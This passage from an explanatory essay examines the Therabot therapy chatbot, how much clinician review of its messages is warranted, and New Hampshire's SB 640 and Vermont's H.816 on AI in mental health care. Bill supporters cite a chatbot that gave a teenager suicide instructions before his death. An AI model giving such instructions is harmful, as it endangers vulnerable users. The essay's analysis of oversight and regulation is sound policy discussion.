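Jacobson wanted a larger trial before releasing Therabot, and he also wanted to compare it directly with human therapists. He told The Dartmouth in *Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson* (2025) that it was "probably not inferior to them." Testing this would take many more people than the first trial. Therabot beat the waitlist by 3.5 points on the depression questionnaire. Researchers would need roughly four times as many people to rule out that it is even 1.75 points worse than a therapist as they would to detect a 3.5-point difference, because the required number grows with the square of the precision.

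### Therabot's status in 2026

Jacobson's tone has become more optimistic. In July 2026 he published an essay in *Science* as a finalist for a prize for AI-accelerated research. "We expect that this intervention could lead to a regime change in the field," he wrote, as quoted by Geisel School of Medicine. Around September, the school reported, he told the television station WMUR that critics often overlook that "most folks are not accessing a human already."

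Therabot was still used only in research in August 2026, and Heinz could not tell Valley News when or whether it would reach the market. Dartmouth reported in July that several trials in different clinical settings were finishing or about to start. Jacobson has been working to license the technology, recruit managers and find funding for Therabot Labs, according to Dartmouth News' *Brian Pogue and Nick Jacobson to Receive Innovation Awards* (2026).

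It is unclear who would decide that Therabot is ready. In 2025 Jacobson hoped that a trial against human therapists would help it win clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). But Heinz told Valley News in 2026 that he doesn't think Therabot will ever get FDA approval, because the agency is used to products that stay the same and this one keeps changing. If he is right, the decision may fall largely to the company that would profit from the release, unless states or another regulator step in.

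### Whether supervised chatbots can ease the shortage

A Depresh Mode listener asked how a chatbot that needs clinical oversight solves anything. The chatbot is meant to make up for a shortage of clinicians, so needing clinicians to supervise it seems to run into the same shortage.

Jacobson replied that oversight can start high and be reduced later. The team read every message in the first trial because nobody had run one like it. In later trials, software would flag messages that need human attention, and people would read only those. He wants to adjust the level of oversight as evidence of safety accumulates.

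This is a good answer. By the estimate in the previous section, one person reading every message could cover about four times as many users as a therapist could treat. But there may be more than a hundred potential patients for every clinician, so chatbots can close most of that gap only if people stop reading most of the messages.

In his reply, Jacobson still has a human look at the flagged messages, and he expects human therapists to remain a large part of the care system.

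### What evidence would justify less reading

There appear to be no public thresholds for these reductions. In the interview, Jacobson's test was that the first trial had not produced "some kind of huge negative outcome." This test is too weak, because a trial with 106 users could easily miss a rare but serious harm.

Before staff stop reading every message, they should know how many dangerous messages the software misses. In one more trial, they could read every message without seeing the software's flags, then compare the messages they judge dangerous with those the software flagged.

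Even if the software had flagged all 15 of the safety concerns that led staff to intervene, the first trial would have been too small to show that it rarely misses one. Software that misses 18% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 15. To show with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1%, the team would need about 300 cases with no misses. At the first trial's rate of 15 interventions per 106 users, that would take about 2,100 users. A trial of that size seems feasible, and Jacobson already wants a larger one.

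Software seems to be worse at finding faulty replies than at finding users in danger, so the team would need separate evidence on faulty replies. Staff could keep reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. If they read one in ten, they could estimate how often the chatbot makes mistakes, but they would miss most of the individual mistakes.

The team could then randomly assign some users to full review and others to review of flagged messages only. This would show whether full review leads to more corrections, more calls to people at risk or milder symptoms. The trial probably could not detect a difference in suicide attempts because they are too rare, so the team would have to keep counting them after release.

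Removing the human reviewers completely would require much stronger evidence. Researchers would have to show that users in danger do as well without a call from staff, and it's hard to see how they could test that ethically.

Oversight should also be able to increase again. Evidence about one underlying model only partly applies to its replacement, so it would make sense to return to full review for a while after each major change.

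### New Hampshire's Senate Bill 640

In January 2026 New Hampshire's legislature took up Senate Bill 640 (SB 640), a bill introduced by Republican senator Howard Pearl that would have required full review. The original version, in New Hampshire General Court's *Bill Text* (2026), would have let a licensed mental health professional use AI to interact with clients if the professional "reviews all such interactions in a timely manner." The professional would also have had to obtain the client's written consent and take full responsibility for everything the AI produced.

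The bill did not define "timely" or require the review before the client saw a reply, so it seems to have allowed review after the reply was sent, as in the Therabot trial. But the reviewer had to be a licensed professional, whereas the trial's reviewers included other staff.

Jacobson testified against the bill at its Senate hearing. According to Citizens Count's *Should NH restrict the use of AI in mental health practice*, he said the bill's review requirements made deploying these tools "impractical" and would "turn scalable care back into unscalable care." He added that the bill would penalize responsible developers and clinicians without stopping teenagers from downloading AI models onto their phones.

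He and Heinz made a similar argument in a New Hampshire Union Leader opinion piece, *Bill Doesn't Protect NH From AI Harm, It Assures It*. In a passage quoted by Geisel School of Medicine, they wrote that the bill would burden tested platforms while a teenager could still "pour out her struggles to ChatGPT with no safeguards whatsoever."

They were right that the burden was uneven. The original bill exempted publicly available self-help materials that don't claim to offer professional services. A general-purpose chatbot could probably have used that exemption, but an app that advertised itself as a therapist could not, because the bill banned anyone from offering licensed services through AI unless a licensed professional delivered them. But "no safeguards whatsoever" was an exaggeration, since ChatGPT gives crisis resources to users who mention suicide.

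The bill's supporters thought the danger justified strict rules. Pearl said that consumers needed protection because using these tools could end in self-harm or suicide, and that only licensed professionals should offer treatment. Lynn Courier, director of the state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, argued that AI lacks the critical thinking that therapy requires. She cited a teenager who had died by suicide after a chatbot gave him instructions. David Prescott, a licensed clinician who had studied therapy chatbots, backed the bill in *Support SB640*. The supporters' best argument is that the state already requires human therapists to qualify before they treat anyone, so it would be odd to let a program do the same work with no qualified person in charge.

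### The Senate's amendment and the bill's defeat

The Senate amended the bill and passed it on 12 March. New Hampshire General Court's *SB640 (2026) Detail* (2026) shows that senators replaced the requirement to review every interaction with a ban on AI providing therapeutic communication "without the involvement of" a licensed professional. Professionals could use tools that were FDA-authorized "and/or" compliant with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, if they exercised due diligence. The amendment also created a commission to study the law's effects.

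This version came much closer to what Jacobson wanted. A clinician who read only flagged messages might well have counted as involved, although the bill didn't define the word. A chatbot could also have qualified as an approved tool by protecting users' data, without any evidence that it was safe or effective. Jacobson's published criticisms concern the original version, and he does not appear to have commented publicly on this one.

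The New Hampshire Psychological Association (NHPA) still opposed the bill. In an April letter, NHPA (2026) objected that HIPAA covers privacy, not safety. It also argued that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI would escape the rules through their disclaimers, while clinicians would be held responsible for software they don't control. The association wanted lawmakers to drop everything except a broader study commission.

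Whether general chatbots would have escaped is less certain. The Senate had removed the exemption for self-help materials, and its definition of therapeutic communication included offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress, which ChatGPT often does. But the definition covered only communication "intended" to address a person's mental health, and a company could have argued that its general-purpose product was not intended for that.

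The House rejected the bill by voice vote on 14 May 2026, according to the official docket in New Hampshire General Court's *SB640-FN* (2026). Its committee had recommended rejection by 11 votes to 1. In New Hampshire House's *House Journal No. 13* (2026), the committee cited the subject's technical complexity and the risk of banning useful tools by accident. It also criticized "rigid consent requirements," although the Senate had already removed the consent rules.

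Valley News later reported that the bill had been referred to a study committee, but the official record doesn't support this. The docket shows no referral, and the New Hampshire Senate's *Senate Journal* (2026) lists SB 640 separately from the bills that the House sent for further study. The House committee only suggested that the issues "be further considered." The newspaper may have meant the commission that the Senate proposed, which failed along with the bill.

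### Stricter review in Vermont

Vermont's stricter law, H.816, took effect in 2026 and requires a licensed professional to check any mental health advice written by AI before the patient sees it, according to Valley News. HMP Global's *Vermont Bill Would Limit AI in Mental Health Care* (2026) describes the aim as leaving diagnosis, treatment plans and therapeutic decisions to professionals.

This can stop a bad reply, but the wait for approval would make a live conversation nearly impossible. Jacobson's objection to SB 640 therefore applies more strongly to Vermont's rule.

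The Vermont law is aimed at clinicians, so it does little for someone who uses a consumer chatbot alone. Its sponsor, Representative Daisy Berbeco, told Valley News that it was not meant to regulate technology companies. She told VTDigger that she wanted clinicians to use AI without letting it replace their own skills (*What's AI's place in mental health care*, 2026). The bill also asked the state's licensing office to recommend further rules by 15 January 2027.

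Other states have tried different approaches. Citizens Count reports that Illinois lets clinicians use AI for tasks such as notes and billing but bars it from therapeutic communication with clients. Nevada bans AI systems designed to provide professional mental health care. California regulates companion chatbots, which must tell users they are talking to AI and have a plan for responding to suicidal thoughts.

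Strict laws may also slow the research that would show whether less oversight is safe. Deborah Warner, who asked New Hampshire lawmakers to study SB 640 further, said the Illinois law had forced Dartmouth researchers to end a collaboration with the University of Chicago on AI tools for mental health. She did not name the project or the part of the law responsible.

### Is Jacobson's position consistent?

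Jacobson may seem to have contradicted himself. In 2025 he called for heavy oversight and described reading nearly every message himself for half of the trial. Less than a year later, he opposed a bill that would have required clinicians to do much the same. He had said that oversight should fall as evidence grows, but no results from a larger Therabot trial appear to have been published in between. And if Therabot wasn't ready for release, a law that made its release impractical would have done little harm in the short term. His company would also benefit from lighter rules.

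In his defense, a research team can relax its own rules after a good trial, but SB 640 had no way to reduce the review requirement as evidence improved, so it would have kept the first stage of his plan in place until legislators changed the law. It would also have placed the heaviest burden on clinicians using specialized tools, which might have pushed people toward general chatbots that nobody supervises. Jacobson does not oppose regulation in general, and he told Depresh Mode that "a lot more" needed to be in place to prevent harm.

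On balance, Jacobson's position is consistent, and he was right to object to SB 640 as a permanent rule that missed the most widely used chatbots. He was less convincing in treating full review as unreasonable in itself, because he had not yet published evidence that anything less was safe enough. A better bill would have required full review at first and let a regulator approve lighter review for any chatbot whose developer could show that its software misses very little.

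Such a bill would also have to settle who is responsible when something goes wrong. Dominic Candido, the outside psychologist who spoke to Valley News, pointed out that he has a fiduciary duty to his patients, meaning he must act in their best interests. "The app doesn't really have that," he said. The original SB 640 made the clinician responsible for everything the AI wrote, which is reasonable if the clinician reads it all. It would be unfair under Jacobson's plan, where a clinician might never see the message that caused the harm. If developers want clinicians to read less, they should accept more responsibility.
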